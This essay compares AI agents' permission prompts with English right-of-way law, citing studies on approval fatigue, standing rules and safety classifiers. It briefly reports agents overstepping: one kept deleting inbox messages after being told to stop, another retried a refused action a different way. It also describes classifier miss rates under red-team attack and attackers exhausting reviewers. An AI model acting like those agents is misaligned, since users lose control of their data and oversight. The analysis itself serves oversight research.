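A register would work better for software than for villagers, because an agent could check it before every action, whereas a walker may never hear of a highway statement. But the burden of registering would fall on the people who wanted protection, and those who had never heard of the register would have none. The register would also list what people most want to keep private, which would make it a target for theft.

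Most of the evidence on the burden of permission requests concerns agents that send them to their own users. These requests are fairly easy to judge, because a user who has told an agent to fix a program has some idea why it might need to delete a file. She would know much less about the reasons for a request from a stranger's agent.

### What people do when an agent asks

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, for a long time asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March. By August, they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that Amazon's rival agent, Kiro, asked before 15.8% of its actions over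 one week and that users approved 97.1% of the requests.

These rates do not prove that people had stopped reading, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, so they were willing to say no when the decision looked important.

Many users avoided permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with every tool trusted. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. The prompts often tell them little, because they show a command but not what it will do to the files.

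To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

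People do better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew the game was testing them. The average player still missed one threat in three, and 7% of players approved everything. About 35% caught every threat, but many did so partly by blocking safe commands too. An agent's real requests are much more boring, which probably makes the rare dangerous one easier to miss.

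Habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people as they reviewed code that AI agents had proposed for shared software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of detailed comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust. But the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

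### A hundred requests a day

Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Suppose, for example, that Mrs Hale uses an agent that asks her permission 100 times a day.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how long such decisions take. They gave 80 people 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the user can spot the problem only if she knows what the agent did earlier.

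Each participant saw one of four kinds of prompt. The table shows the median decision time multiplied by 100, which is only a rough estimate for a whole day.

| What the prompt shows | Seconds per request | Time for 100 requests | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 | 27 minutes | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 23.4 | 39 minutes | 43.3% | 90.0% |
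| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 | 64 minutes | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 33.2 | 55 minutes | 24.2% | 85.8% |

If one of Mrs Hale's 100 requests is unsafe, the best prompt reduces her chance of approving it from 55% to 24%. But it takes her another 28 minutes a day, and she would wrongly refuse about 14 harmless requests instead of eight. The last prompt's advantage over the log may be due to chance, but both clearly took more time and effort than the short description.

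Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. If Mrs Hale spreads the same hours over five days, the best prompts would take up almost a quarter of her four hours a day. Her decisions would also probably get worse as the day went on, whereas the people in the experiment had only 12 to make.

Suppose five organisations each run an agent that wants something from Mrs Hale, and each agent asks her 100 times a day. At 33.2 seconds per request, she would spend more than four and a half hours a day answering all 500. An English landowner can put up one sign and leave it there, because the judges in *Winterburn* did not want owners to have to keep confronting people. A rule that every agent must ask about every crossing would place that burden on Mrs Hale.

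*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar concerns in the industry. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Google DeepMind has anticipated attackers deliberately wearing reviewers down with requests, getting them to approve the one that matters.

### Why standing rules often fail to settle anything

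Mrs Hale could save time by writing her rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went further than the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

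One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had referred to it. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who set standing rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who decided every action and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. Of the 140 standing rules, 114 were set to "ask", so most decided nothing in advance. When the agent asked, the rule-writers approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, including 17 of the 23 requests to read private messages. The rules did not reliably save time either. Rule-writers spent 129 seconds, including setup, while people who decided every action spent 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per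 action.

Yan cannot say why the rule-writers approved more. Having written a rule may have made them feel safe, and participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. Participants had nothing real at stake. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, although the first 94 people gave a similar result.

A sign on Mrs Hale's gatepost saying "Private yard, no way through" works because she does not have to answer anyone who reads it. A sign saying "Please ask at the house" would bring every visitor to her door, where she might find it awkward to refuse. In the experiment, every request to read private information was unnecessary, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them all without losing anything. Only ten of the 35 rule-writers chose it.

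Rules also work only if the agent obeys them. Yan recounts the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a set of interviews with software practitioners, describes one person who refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. A landowner's sign has a legal effect even when trespassers ignore it, but a written instruction to an agent needs separate software to enforce it.

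That software can misapply the rule. Yan also built a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories so that a user's rules can apply to them. In a simulation of "never" rules, it let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### When approvals start to look like permission

If Mrs Hale approves the same request every day for a month, a helpful agent might reasonably stop asking. Yan similarly suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule allowing such messages, which the user would confirm.

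Without that last step, the agent would gain a right by long use, and in weeks instead of 20 years. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to get work done. In *Sunningwell*, the rectors' toleration counted against them partly because the public had an interest in keeping long-used places open, but no comparable interest supports a software company that wants to skip a prompt.

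Even when a user has consented to something, an AI can misjudge what the consent covers. Anthropic tested a classifier, an AI model that reviews Claude Code's actions, on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already agreed. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this to cover overwriting the project's history.

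English law handles this better, because a right of way gained by walking does not include a right to drive. Likewise, an AI agent with permission to tidy a folder should have to ask again before deleting a folder.

### Where land law is a poor guide

A landowner has years to object because a single crossing usually does little harm. Over 20 years of daily walks, Mr Price crosses the yard about 7,300 times. An AI agent may do harm the first time it oversteps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. In that time, it could delete a folder or send an email.

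People can still object quickly if they are watching. In the same report, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving every action and instead object occasionally. This suits someone watching a familiar agent on her own screen, but it would not help her against an agent working for somebody else, because she cannot see that person's screen.

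A sensible compromise would be for the agent to ask beforehand only about actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. If Kiro's ratio of requests to actions applied to Mrs Hale, her 100 daily requests would represent about 630 actions, about five of them irreversible. Even with the slower prompts, she could answer those five requests in less than three minutes. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards.

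But Anthropic's figure relies on an AI model's judgment of individual actions, and some boundary crossings are irreversible in ways a computer would not record. If an agent reads Mrs Hale's messages, the messages are unchanged, but she cannot make the agent's owner forget what they said.

The most important difference is the effect of silence. If Mrs Hale says nothing for long enough, she can lose the power to keep Mr Price out of her yard. But nobody thinks a doctor who has examined a patient every year for 20 years may continue after she says no. People should be able to withdraw access to their bodies, private messages and medical records, however long they have put up with it.

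The usual reasons for prescription are also weaker for AI agents. Prescription exists partly because witnesses forget when a path came into use, but a company can keep a dated log of what its agent did. A company might come to rely on the access, as Mr Price relies on his short cut. That reliance could justify notice before the access ends, but not a permanent right.

Immunity is the best model for these things. A person should be protected without doing anything, and an AI agent should need her express consent. The law already spares some landowners, such as children, from having to object. Claude Code has a limited version of this immunity. According to Anthropic, its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to send them has to leave the mode that uses the classifier or run the command herself.

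Immunity would be too strict in some emergencies. Someone unconscious after a car crash cannot agree to surgery in advance, as davidad's patient can, and an AI system that waited for her consent might let her die. Immunity would also be a nuisance in trivial matters. If every agent needed express permission to message Mrs Hale, none could message her to ask for that permission.

Critch's boundaries can also surround a group, such as a family or a nation, and somebody would have to decide who can let an AI system across. In land law, this depends on who owns the land, which is why Texaco's permission sign did not protect the Dunhams. A family has no registered owner, and its members may disagree about whether to let the system across.

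### Software that watches for people

Mrs Hale might not have to do the watching herself, because software could object for her. This already happens with programming agents. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told to look for a safer way and not to evade the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

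In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, and it did not get worse in long sessions. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so having a tired person also review every command would have raised the total only to 943.

Software could also save a lot of time. In a week of internal testing at Amazon, Kiro's permission rules handled about 70% of actions and an AI reviewer looked at the other 30%, usually in under a second. The reviewer referred about 2% of its cases to the user, or roughly 0.6% of all actions. At that rate, Mrs Hale's 630 actions a day would lead to about four requests instead of 100. Amazon's engineers may not be typical users, but even 20 requests a day would be a large improvement.

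The remaining mistakes could be serious. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier with invented dangerous actions designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these kinds of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

These classifiers also work for the agent's user. They check whether the user wanted the action, which does little to protect a third party whose boundary the agent might cross. If Mr Price tells his agent to find out when Mrs Hale is usually away, a classifier that checks only his wishes may not flag the request. Mrs Hale would need her own software, or a rule that other people's agents must follow even if she has none. Software from the company whose agents are trying to cross her boundary would be a poor substitute, since that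 company has a reason to let them through.

To filter out manipulation, her own assistant would have to read her messages and know her well enough to judge what might influence her. She would be giving one AI system deep access to keep the others out. That may be worthwhile if the assistant is loyal and secure, but she would need a way to check that it is.

Objections that take almost no effort could also become a problem. Putting up a sign or writing a letter takes a little effort, and a landowner does it only for land she thinks is hers. An assistant could object to thousands of things a day, including a delivery robot on the pavement outside her house or a search engine that lists her business. This is Lakin's worry about mugging on a much larger scale. When Mrs Hale and Mr Price argue about the edge of her yard, they can start with the title plan. No similar document shows how far a person's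 control over her attention or reputation extends, so people would first have to agree on which objections an AI system must obey.
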